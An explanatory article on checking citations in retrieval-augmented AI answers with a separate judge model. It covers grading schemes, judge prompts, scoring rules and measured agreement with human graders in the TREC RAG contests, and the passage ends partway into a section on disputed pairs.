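# Grading citations in AI answers with a stronger, separate judge model

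## Citations in AI answers and the judges that check them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write by training on a vast body of text. It can answer a factual question from its training alone, but the reader then has no source to check. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and reported that it produced more specific and more factual text than a comparable model relying on training alone. AI search engines now work this way and cite their sources, as do research agents, which run many searches and write long reports.

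A cited page can be real and on topic but still contradict the answer that cites it. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example with a question about Germany's unemployment rate in 2020. The answer gives 4.31%, a rise of 1.17% from the year before, and cites a statistics website. The cited page gives a rate of 3.81% and a rise of 0.67%.

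A statement and the passage it cites form a claim-citation pair, so an answer with twenty statements and two citations for each has forty pairs. The answering model writes the answer, and the judge is a second language model that receives a pair and returns a grade. The pair about Germany gets the grade "no support". If the page had given 4.31% but nothing about the year before, the grade would be "partial support", and with both figures on the page it would be "full support".

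### Existence, support and use

An AI answer can cite a source that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a judge sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Looking up the source can catch this error without a judge model. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and agents, then looked for the ones that failed in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Depending on the model, 3% to 13% of the addresses were dead and had no archived copy, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing addresses and let them revise their answers, dead links fell below 1%.

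A citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an entry from a court filing that cites a real decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, by the correct volume and page, for a sentence about a lawyer's "nondelegable" duty to supervise. The sentence appears nowhere in the opinion. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit of agents answering biomedical questions, only 37% of the citations to real papers fully supported the claim beside them.

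A cited source can support a claim even if the model didn't use it to produce that claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their hypothetical example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" from its training, then cites a retrieved document that happens to contain the same fact. A reader can still check the claim against the document, but would be misled by taking the citation as a sign that the system consulted the literature. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes such a case, in which a medical system recalls a drug interaction from training and cites a paper that happens to confirm it.

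Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tampered with sources to measure how often answers come from memory. They picked a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that repeats the original value must have taken it from memory. Across six fairly small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. But for one model, the rate of answering from memory rose from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible dates.

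An automatic support checker could not distinguish claims made from memory from other claims. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation does not quite fit their own test. The tampering had removed the original value from the passages, so an accurate checker should have failed those pairs, but the one they used did not detect the mismatch. Their point holds for unaltered sources, where the passage agrees with the claim and "full support" is the right grade whether or not the model used the passage. Detecting whether the model used it requires intervening on the documents, as in this test, or on the model's internal workings, as van Dort and Heuss prefer, and a judge given only a claim and a passage can do neither.

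"Citation faithfulness" has two meanings in the literature. Wallat and colleagues require that the document support the statement and also have causally influenced it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) and *Verified Misguidance* (2026) use the term for support alone. From here on, "citation faithfulness" means only that the cited passage supports the claim.

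### From human raters to prompted models

People checked citations before models did. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined the standard that later work starts from, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A statement s meets the standard if an ordinary reader of a passage P would affirm "According to P, s," whether or not the passage is true. In their running example, the passage gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although 25 is not in the passage, because the standard allows the reader to do arithmetic.

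Raters first decide whether they can understand the statement in its context, and then whether the source supports the whole statement. For example, they can understand "he was 25 years old" only if the conversation makes clear who "he" is and what time is meant. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) asked several raters these two questions about each answer, took the majority verdict, and scored a system by the share of its answers that passed.

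Human checking is slow, and Yue and colleagues cite a cost of about one dollar per example. Bohnet and colleagues therefore also ran an automatic version, AutoAIS, which replaces the human raters with an entailment model, a comparatively small language model trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. AutoAIS scores correlated strongly with the human ones. The researchers recommended AutoAIS for use during development and kept human ratings as the final measure.

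Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built this kind of check into ALCE, a benchmark that many later studies adopted. It makes two passes over an answer:

- For citation recall, the entailment model reads all the passages that a statement cites, joined together, and decides whether the statement follows from them.
- For citation precision, it looks for idle citations. A citation counts as irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the remaining citations support it just as well without it.

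The entailment model returns only yes or no, so it can't register partial support. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason their precision scores can fall below those of human raters. One of their baselines also shows that a passage's support for a statement is weak evidence that the answering model used it. ChatGPT answered questions without any documents, and a search then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. On one set of questions, the entailment model still graded about 27% of the statements as supported, compared with 74% when ChatGPT had the passages to work from.

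The next step was to instruct a general model instead of using a specialised one. Yue and colleagues gave ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two open models written definitions of the possible errors and asked for a label. The labels distinguish a source that contradicts the claim from one that has too little information to support it. The models did reasonably well but tended to miss numbers and contextual details, which is where the German example goes wrong. In the same year, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of what they called "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4's choice between two chatbot answers matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. The study measured which answers people prefer, so its result applies to citations only by analogy.

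*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of checker against the same human ratings of individual statements. The entailment check behind citation recall had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o reached about 0.45 with a version of the scheme from Yue and colleagues, 0.61 with a different scheme, and 0.73 as the core of CiteEval's own method, which also uses the retrieved passages that the answer did not cite. Switching to a general model therefore helped little until the instructions improved. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the entailment model, which tests only for support, because the raters scored overall citation quality from 1 to 5, including redundancy and the credibility of the source.

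Prompted judges are now the usual choice for this work. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, GPT-5.4 rates each pair from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 mean no support, 3 means partial support, and 4 and 5 mean full support. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) fetch the page behind every link in a research report and have a judge check the facts against it. Citations from leading models passed this check only 39% to 77% of the time. Such figures depend on the judge's accuracy, and judges and people do not always agree. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) found that they disagree most often when support is partial.

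### Measuring a judge against people

To test a judge, researchers have people grade a sample of pairs and treat those human labels as the truth, a convention, since people misread passages too. The simplest comparison uses two grades, which means deciding beforehand on which side partial support falls. Take 100 pairs, of which people grade 80 as supported:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
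|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| People: not supported | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The judge wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 supported pairs, a false fail rate of 5%. It wrongly accepts 5 of the 20 unsupported ones, a false pass rate of 25%. Dividing those five false passes by all 100 pairs would give only 5% and hide the fact that the judge accepts a quarter of the bad citations. The judge's overall pass rate is 81%, close to the true 80%, because the four false fails happen to nearly cancel the five false passes. A judge's average can therefore be accurate even when its verdicts on individual pairs are unreliable.

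Other authors name the same quantities differently. Verma, for instance, treats catching a bad citation as the goal and reports "recall", the share of bad citations that the model flags (75% in this table), and a "false positive rate", the share of good citations that it flags (5%).

Agreement is the share of pairs on which judge and people give the same grade, here 76 plus 15, or 91%. The figure flatters the judge when most pairs are good. A judge that passed everything without reading would agree with people on 80% of these pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

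κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People pass 80% of the pairs and the judge passes 81%. If the two graded independently at those rates, both would pass a pair with probability 0.80 × 0.81 = 0.648 and both would fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.038. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.686. Kappa is (0.91 − 0.686) / (1 − 0.686), or about 0.71. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. The entailment model in ALCE matched human verdicts on citation recall 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70.

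Kappa has its own weakness because it changes with the share of bad citations. If the same judge, with the same 5% and 25% error rates, grades a better answering model, 95 of whose 100 citations are good, agreement rises to 94% but kappa falls to about 0.53. In extreme cases kappa stops making sense. Verma had three legal analysts grade the same ten citations from legal briefs. All three agreed on 80% of them, yet a version of kappa for several graders came out at −0.07, slightly worse than chance. Kappas from studies with different shares of bad citations are not directly comparable, so the two error rates are safer to compare.

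Two rules are commonly used to choose the judge for such a check. Capability ordering is the rule that the judge should be more capable than the answering model. Separation is the rule that a model should never grade its own answers, in case it shows self-preference, a tendency to grade its own output more favourably than equally good output from others. Zheng and colleagues made an early case for strong judges and also raised the worry about self-preference, but had too little data to settle it. If capability ordering is right for citations, a weaker judge should make more errors in at least one row of the table above. If separation matters, a judge should have a higher false pass rate on its own model's bad citations than on equally bad ones from another model.

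## How a citation check works, from answer to score

A citation check scores a written answer in six steps. A program extracts the statements and their citations, splits sentences that make more than one claim, and fetches the text behind each citation. The judge reads each claim beside its source text and returns a grade, and the program combines the grades into a score. The choices made at each step can greatly change the score the same answer receives.

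In a hypothetical example, an AI answer correctly states Germany's unemployment rate and the rise in unemployment, and adds two other statements. The statistics page it cites gives only the rate and the rise.

| Sentence | Citation |
|---|---|
| 1. Germany's unemployment rate was 3.81% in 2020, largely because of the pandemic. | statistics page |
| 2. Economists expected it to fall in 2021. | none |
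| 3. The 2020 rate was up 0.67% on the year before. | statistics page |

### Extracting the pairs

Research agents usually write in Markdown, a simple markup language, so a program can find the citations without a language model. Onweller and colleagues' parser first removes blocks of code, where brackets mean something else. It then finds numbered references, footnotes and links, expands a range such as "1–3" into three citations, and merges repeated addresses so the checker fetches each page only once.

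The program must also decide which sentences a citation covers. Writers often support several sentences with one citation at the end, so Onweller and colleagues let a citation cover all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. In the example, the citation after sentence 3 also covers sentence 2. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. They use a narrower rule and count a citation only for the nearest claim before it, so sentence 2 would have no citation.

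For most models in that study the rule hardly matters, because they cite a source after nearly every claim. But GPT-4.1 mini tends to put its citations at the end of the answer, so its share of cited claims is 50% if each citation covers one claim, 72% if it covers up to two, and 86% if it covers up to five. Letting a citation cover several claims can pair a source with unrelated sentences, while limiting it to one can cause a supported sentence to be treated as uncited. The organisers of TREC, a long-running series of contests in search technology, avoided this problem in 2024 by requiring each system to submit its answer sentence by sentence, with a separate list of citations for each (*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*).

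Sentence 1 makes a claim about the rate and a claim about its cause, and the page supports only the first. A judge that grades the whole sentence should return "partial support". If the program splits the sentence first, the judge can return "full support" for the rate and "no support" for the cause. Splitting can also change the score. A sentence with three facts, two of them in the source, gets half credit when graded as a whole but two thirds when graded as three separate claims. If the check has only pass and fail, the whole sentence fails.

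If sentences aren't split before grading, the score partly depends on their length. Zhang and colleagues graded whole sentences. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% of its claims under 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 81% and 72%. Claude Opus 5 also wrote more than twice as many long claims as GPT-5.4, which lowered its average further. Length explains only part of the gap between the models, since GPT-5.4 did better in every length band.

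Short claims can lose their context. Xu and colleagues give the example of "It establishes the concept of inertia", which a judge cannot assess without knowing what "it" is. They put all the statements of an answer into one prompt so the model can work out what words like "it" refer to. Zhang and colleagues instead show the judge the user's question, which often describes the patient the claim is about.

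### Fetching the source

With the pairs in hand, the checker fetches each cited page. Onweller and colleagues then apply three tests, each harder to pass than the one before:

- **Link works.** The address must return readable content. Missing pages, timeouts and blocked access fail, and the test needs no language model.
- **Relevant content.** A judge reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the same topic as the claim.
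- **Fact check.** A judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page. The claim passes if the page supports it or is consistent with it. It fails if the page contradicts it, lacks the information or leaves the matter uncertain.

The tests covered reports that 14 models wrote in answer to 130 research questions. For the 11 leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but factual accuracy ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks and 94% of its cited pages were relevant, yet only 48% of its claims passed the fact check. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. The three open models scored between 24% and 51% on factual accuracy and produced a cited report for at most 40% of the questions.

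The remaining claims were not necessarily false. The fact check has no partial grade, so sentence 1 in the example would fail even though its figure is correct. The researchers also calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

They next varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and other actions) that an agent could make while writing a report. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual accuracy fell by an average of about 42 percentage points across two models, while links and relevance stayed above 92%. Accuracy fell much further for GPT-5.4, from 79% to 17%, than for Claude Opus 4.6, from 80% to 58%. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls.

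Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model with more material to combine mixes up which source each piece came from. The experiment does not test that explanation directly. Agents that search more may also write more text per citation, and the parser would then pair each source with more claims. Whatever the cause, an agent's citation score depends on how much it searched, so a fair comparison between two agents needs similar search limits.

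A citation check should record pages it cannot open separately from pages that do not support the claim, because a subscriber may be able to read an article that blocks the checker. In *InsightRAG*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 84 claim-citation pairs from AI-written surveys of scientific literature. They could not verify the references in ten pairs and counted those pairs as unsupported. That is reasonable when a reference may not exist, but it would be unfair to a paywalled one.

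### What the judge must see

A judge can compare a claim only with text it receives. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate. The researchers showed this answer to a judge three times without the passages, and the judge found no error each time. When they included the passages, the judge pointed to one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

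Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured the effect on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or not. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects and the share of supported claims that it accepts. Guessing gives 0.5, while a judge with a false fail rate of 5% and a false pass rate of 25%, like the one in the previous section's table, would score 0.85.

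Three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and 0.775 to 0.795 when they also saw the source document. One judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it still scored lower than the cheapest judge did with it. With the document, the share of supported claims wrongly rejected fell from 43% to 15%. Together with the balanced accuracy, the 15% figure implies that the judge still accepted more than a quarter of the unsupported claims.

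This result casts doubt on checks that show the judge only a reference entry. Lin and colleagues report that the cited sources support 86% of the claims in surveys their system wrote, but the judge usually saw a cited paper's title and address, not its text. A title can show that a paper is on topic, but rarely that it contains a particular finding. In a smaller test, the judge read the full papers and found at least partial support for 13 of their system's 14 claims.

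A score's meaning depends on how much of the source the judge sees. Zhang and colleagues showed the judge only the quotation attached to each claim, to test whether a busy clinician could verify the claim on the spot. It found full support for 37% of Claude Opus 5's claims. When a model then searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read for the missing evidence, the figure rose to 85%. The first figure measures how often the quotations fully supported the claims, and the second measures how often the source material did.

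Giving the judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues used RAG answers in which people had marked the errors. Without a source, the judge made an average of 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer. It made 7.5 with the correct source and 20.9 with a source of similar length from a different question. If a fetcher returns a login page or the wrong article, the judge could therefore wrongly fail many citations.

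A correct answer written by a person can also mislead the judge. For news summaries, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.769 when it was given only the original article. Its accuracy fell to 0.618 when the researchers added a correct summary as a reference, because it began to reject sentences that the article supported but that were missing from the summary. On questions with a single correct answer, adding a reference helped.

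Irrelevant material did less harm. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the correct source with two, five or ten irrelevant documents, the judge's recall (the share of marked errors it found) fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. Very long documents may be harder. On one set of long-document summaries, adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

Most of a source is irrelevant to any one claim. When the researchers showed the judge only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. But false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance. When they instead removed those sentences and kept the rest, false complaints nearly tripled.

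A check could therefore start with short extracts and show the judge the full page before recording a failure. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from 166 answers, one judge and one run, and a small language model decided which complaints matched a marked error.

### Full, partial and no support

The three grades in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* have these definitions:

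- **Full support:** the passage supports all of the information in the claim.
- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of the information, but other parts are missing from it.
- **No support:** the passage supports no part of the claim.

One answer in the contest discussed the singer Taylor Swift's relationship with John Mayer, who was 11 years older. It said the age gap and his reputation as a playboy strained the relationship and left her feeling taken advantage of. The cited passage confirms the age gap and the reputation but doesn't mention strain or her feelings. Both the human judge and the GPT-4o judge rated the citation as partial support.

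These definitions work well when a claim adds something to its source, but less well when it overstates the source, because the source then makes the same point more cautiously and no part of the claim is missing. Zhang and colleagues have the judge first decide whether the quotation makes the claim's point at all. If it does, and the claim goes further on that point, the claim overstates the quotation. If the quotation doesn't make the point, the claim adds it.

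Suppose the passage reads: "Doctors may consider a low-salt diet for adults with high blood pressure. In this group, such diets correlate with fewer strokes." Their rules would give these results:

| Claim | How it departs from the passage | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors should put adults with high blood pressure on a low-salt diet. | overstates the strength of the advice | partial |
| Doctors may consider a low-salt diet for all adults. | overstates who the advice is for | partial |
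| Low-salt diets prevent strokes in adults with high blood pressure. | turns a correlation into a cause | partial |
| Doctors may consider a diet with under 5 grams of salt a day for adults with high blood pressure. | adds a figure | partial |
| Doctors may consider a low-salt diet for adults with diabetes. | replaces the group with a different one | none |

The diabetes claim counts as an addition because it replaces the condition in the passage with one the passage never mentions, rather than loosening the original condition. Lin and colleagues also rate a claim that overstates its source as partially supported.

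Additions are far more common than overstatements. Across the fourteen models, the quotations did not fully support 3,145 claims, and the judge classified 2,725 of these, or 87%, as additions. The true share may be higher, because the judge counted a claim that both overstated and added as an overstatement. The distinction is useful for repairs, since a longer or second quotation may fix an addition, but fixing an overstatement requires changing the claim.

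A passage that contradicts the claim is harder to classify. Suppose an answer correctly gives the German rate as 3.81% but puts the rise at 1.17% instead of 0.67%. Under the TREC definitions, this is partial support because the page confirms one of the two figures. Zhang and colleagues use a fourth verdict, "contradicted", which overrides the others if the quotation contradicts any point. Lin and colleagues count contradicted claims as unsupported, but a half-correct sentence also fits their definition of partial support, so the judge has to choose between the two verdicts.

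The fourth verdict is the better solution, since a wrong figure can harm a reader more than a missing one. The check can still score each contradiction 0 and report the number of contradictions separately. Contradictions may be rare. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' study found two among 7,049 claims with a verbatim quotation. However, the models it graded were copying from guidelines they had been given, which is easier than writing a report from many web pages.

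### Instructions for the judge

The GPT-4o judge in the TREC contest worked from a short prompt. It had to consider whether the statement would be accurate if it followed the words "according to the citation", a test Rashkin and colleagues proposed in 2021. It also had to check all of the information and use its best judgment when unsure. It returned one of the three grades with no explanation.

The prompts from 2026 are stricter. Zhang and colleagues forbid the judge to use outside knowledge, as do Lin and colleagues. A judge model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but the grade should depend on whether the cited passage supports that claim. Without this rule, the judge might pass a true claim that the passage doesn't support, or reject a supported claim that conflicts with what it learned.

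An experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that such beliefs interfere. A judge that saw answers without a source rejected 20% of the correct ones. When it also saw the question, it rejected 54%, apparently because the question led it to form its own answer and compare the given answer with it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues show the judge the question but tell it to treat the question as context, never as evidence.

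The judge must also quote its evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' prompt, the judge copies the words that support the claim or reports that it found none. Lin and colleagues mark the pages of the cited paper and require both a passage and a page number. If the paper does not support the claim, the judge gives the closest passage and explains the gap. A person can then review the verdict without reading the whole paper.

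A program can also check that the quoted words appear in the source, which is useful because models sometimes misquote. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only 69% of the quotations that Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied with its answers matched the guideline text, even with allowances for formatting and ellipses. A judge could misquote too.

Zhang and colleagues have the judge write its reasons before its verdict. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first. Lin and colleagues' prompt puts the grade first and the reason near the end, so the judge still explains its grade, but the explanation may not influence it.

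The prompts also differ in how they handle uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues tell the judge to choose the lower of two grades only when it cannot decide between them. Onweller and colleagues fail any claim that is uncertain. Rules like these should reduce false passes but increase false fails. That is sensible in medicine, where a clinician may act on a bad citation, but it gives a system a lower score than a neutral rule would.

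None of these three groups compared a short prompt with a strict one on the same pairs, so there is little direct evidence that each rule helps. Kumar and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. When they numbered the source sentences and made the judge cite one for each error it reported, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by only half a point. This supports requiring the judge to give evidence, although their judge had to support its complaints, while Zhang and colleagues' judge has to support its approvals. In the same experiments, defining what counts as an error removed more false complaints than any other change. Having the judge restate a long source before judging made it less accurate.

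### Claims that need two sources

In the George Harrison example from the previous section, one passage gave both his birth date and the release date of his first solo album. Suppose instead that an answer cites one page for the birth date and another for the release date. Neither page alone supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, but together they do. A check that grades each citation separately would fail both or rate each as partial support.

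When two sources each partially support a claim, the judge has to read them together to determine whether the claim has full support. The sources may cover different halves of the claim, in which case it is fully supported, or they may both cover the same half. Their individual grades are the same in both cases, so adding up the grades can't distinguish them.

Lin and colleagues therefore use a method close to the ALCE benchmark's, but with a prompted judge instead of the entailment model. The judge assesses all the sources together, each source alone, and the group with one source removed at a time.

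Suppose the answer about Harrison also cites a fan page that has neither date. The three sources together support the claim, so it counts as supported. If either the page with the birth date or the page with the release date is removed, the remaining sources no longer support the claim, so both citations are necessary. The other two sources still support the claim without the fan page, and the fan page cannot support it alone, so that citation is idle. The citation precision is two out of three. This method needs seven judgements for the three citations, while grading each claim-source pair once needs three.

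The TREC contest instead judged only the first passage cited for each sentence, although systems could cite up to 20. The organisers did this to save money, and they had also noticed in informal trials that GPT-4o did better with one passage at a time. Under this rule, a sentence that correctly combined two sources could not earn full support. A cheaper compromise is to grade the sentence against each source separately, then have the judge read the sources together only if no single source gives full support.

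### From grades to a score

Before combining the grades, the program needs a rule for sentences without citations. The TREC organisers graded them all as "no support", but some sentences do not need a source. Xu and colleagues exclude sentences that restate the question, draw a conclusion from earlier sentences, or report that the documents contain no answer. One of their examples is a calculation of the calories in an Oreo without its filling. In their human-labelled data, 13% of statements came from something other than the retrieved passages, and most of these were inferred from earlier parts of the answer.

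They also exclude facts that the model added from memory (their example is the chemical formula of phenol), because the retrieved passages contain nothing to cite for them. Excluding these facts is fair if the aim is to measure how well a model uses its documents. But a reader cannot check such a fact from the answer, so a check meant to protect readers should count it as an uncited claim. Sentence 2 in the German example, about what economists expected, is such a claim.

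Zhang and colleagues use a language model to filter out transitions, fragments and refusals. The filter removed few sentences from most models' answers (13 of 549 for GPT-5.4), but it removed 447 of 792 for Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because that model often gave the quotation instead of writing a sentence of its own. A filter can change a score considerably because it changes the number of claims in the denominator.

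The TREC metrics give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision is the average over the claim-citation pairs, so it falls when an answer has poor citations. Weighted recall is the average over all sentences, so it also falls when citations are missing. In the German example, sentence 1 has partial support, sentence 2 has no citation and sentence 3 has full support:

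weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Precision and recall are equal when every sentence has exactly one judged citation. In the contest, two systems had similar precision, 0.717 and 0.698. The first also had a recall of 0.717, but the second had a recall of only 0.445 because it left many sentences uncited. When a check grades several citations per sentence, it needs a single grade for each sentence to calculate recall, such as the grade for the sentence's sources read together. Otherwise a sentence with two good citations would count twice.

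The weight of 0.5 is a convention. An answer with ten partly supported sentences scores the same as one with five fully supported and five unsupported sentences, although a reader would have to treat the two answers very differently. Reporting the number of claims at each grade avoids this. The rules from earlier steps also affect the result, as the German example shows:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
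|---|---|---|
| Weighted precision | (0.5 + 1) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Weighted recall | (0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3 | 0.50 |
| Weighted precision, if the last citation also covers sentence 2 | (0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3 | 0.50 |
| Share that pass, with the same coverage and no partial grade | 1 / 3 | 0.33 |
| Share of cited sentences with full support | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| Share of cited sentences with full or partial support | 2 / 2 | 1.00 |

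Depending on the scoring rule, the same three sentences score anywhere from 0.33 to 1.00, even though the judge reads the page the same way each time. The rule can also change how models compare. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 98% of claims from both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had at least partial support from a verbatim quotation. When only full support counted, GPT-5.4 scored 76% and Claude Opus 5 37%.

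## How well judges agree with people and where they err

The scoring rules above assume the judge's grades are correct. To see how well such grades match people's, the organisers of the 2024 TREC contest had human graders and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assess the same 10,907 claim-citation pairs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the human graders. The pairs came from 45 systems' answers to 36 questions from Bing's search logs, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* gives the full results, and *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter account.

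For 22 of the questions, the graders worked from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's grade before they gave their own.

### Grading from scratch

The graders who worked from scratch covered 6,742 pairs. Each cell below gives the share of those pairs with that combination of grades:

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: none | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
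| People: partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| People: full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| Total | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

GPT-4o and the graders gave the same grade to 56% of the pairs. Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33.

When GPT-4o and the human graders disagreed, GPT-4o gave the higher grade about 70% of the time. It graded 1,211 pairs as "no support", roughly half as many as the human graders did (2,338), and 2,421 as "partial support", compared with their 1,652. The counts for "full support" were closer, at 3,110 for GPT-4o and 2,752 for the human graders.

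The practical effect depends on whether a check passes partial support. With the human grades as the truth, the table gives these error rates:

| Grades that pass | Agreement | Kappa | False fail rate | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full only | 74% | 0.47 | 25% | 27% |
| Full and partial | 75% | 0.37 | 7% | 61% |

Agreement is nearly the same under both rules, but the errors differ greatly. A check that passes partial support would accept about six in ten of the citations that people judged to give no support. Most of those false passes are pairs that GPT-4o graded as partial. A developer who wants to catch such citations should not treat this judge's "partial" as a pass.

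### Grading after seeing the verdict

When the graders could see GPT-4o's grade, agreement rose from 56% to 72%, and kappa from about 0.33 to 0.57. Some of that rise may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. A grader torn between two grades can accept the one GPT-4o gave.

People who saw GPT-4o's grades seem to have deferred to them in doubtful cases and overruled them when they thought the judge plainly wrong. Among pairs that GPT-4o graded as partial, people agreed with it 33% of the time when working from scratch and 59% of the time when they saw its grade. But the share of pairs that GPT-4o graded as full and people graded as none was nearly the same, at 5.9% when people worked from scratch and 6.3% when they saw the grade.

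The higher agreement may have causes other than anchoring. A grader who sees "full support" may reread the passage and find a sentence they had missed, which would make the human grade more accurate. The two conditions also used different questions, and the second set may have been easier. The study did not test for anchoring directly, which would have meant showing graders some deliberately wrong grades and counting how often they kept them. The 56% figure is therefore the better estimate of how often GPT-4o and a person agree independently.

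### Ranking systems

A judge that often errs on individual judgments can still rank systems well. The study measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people who graded from scratch and report a tau of 0.884 for weighted precision and 0.892 for weighted recall. If there are no ties, GPT-4o and the graders ordered about 94% of the pairs of systems the same way. When each system's score on each question counts separately, tau falls to 0.47 for precision and 0.54 for recall. Averaging over many questions cancels much of the random error, and a judge that is equally lenient towards every system does not change their order.

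When people could see the judge's grade, agreement on pairs was higher, but tau for whole systems was lower, at 0.792 and 0.822. Tau was probably lower because an average over 14 questions is less stable than one over 22.

One system ranked last for precision in the human scores and nineteenth in GPT-4o's. The gap probably comes from how many sentences were scored rather than from a difference in judgment, because the human scores for this system cover fewer than two sentences per answer and GPT-4o's cover about fourteen.

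The contest ran again a year later with longer questions and a newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compare the judge's support grades with those of NIST graders on 17 questions. They again find that the judge ranks systems much as people do, and call it a reliable substitute for human grading for that purpose.

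Their tables also show that the new judge is lenient. It gave nearly all of the roughly 55 systems a higher weighted precision than people did, by about 0.13 on average. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct this, because the gap varied a great deal between systems. For example, people scored two systems 0.78 and 0.49, while the judge scored them 0.82 and 0.80. A ranking from such a judge can separate good systems from poor ones, but a small lead is weak evidence that one system is better, and the judge's scores are not estimates of the scores people would have given.

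### The disputed pairs

The organisers also checked the human grades, which this section has so far treated as correct. They drew 15 pairs per question on which GPT-4o and the grader had disagreed, 537 in all. Another person graded these pairs from scratch, as did Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The table shows how often each agreed with GPT-4o or with the first grader, though the study gives only kappas for Llama.

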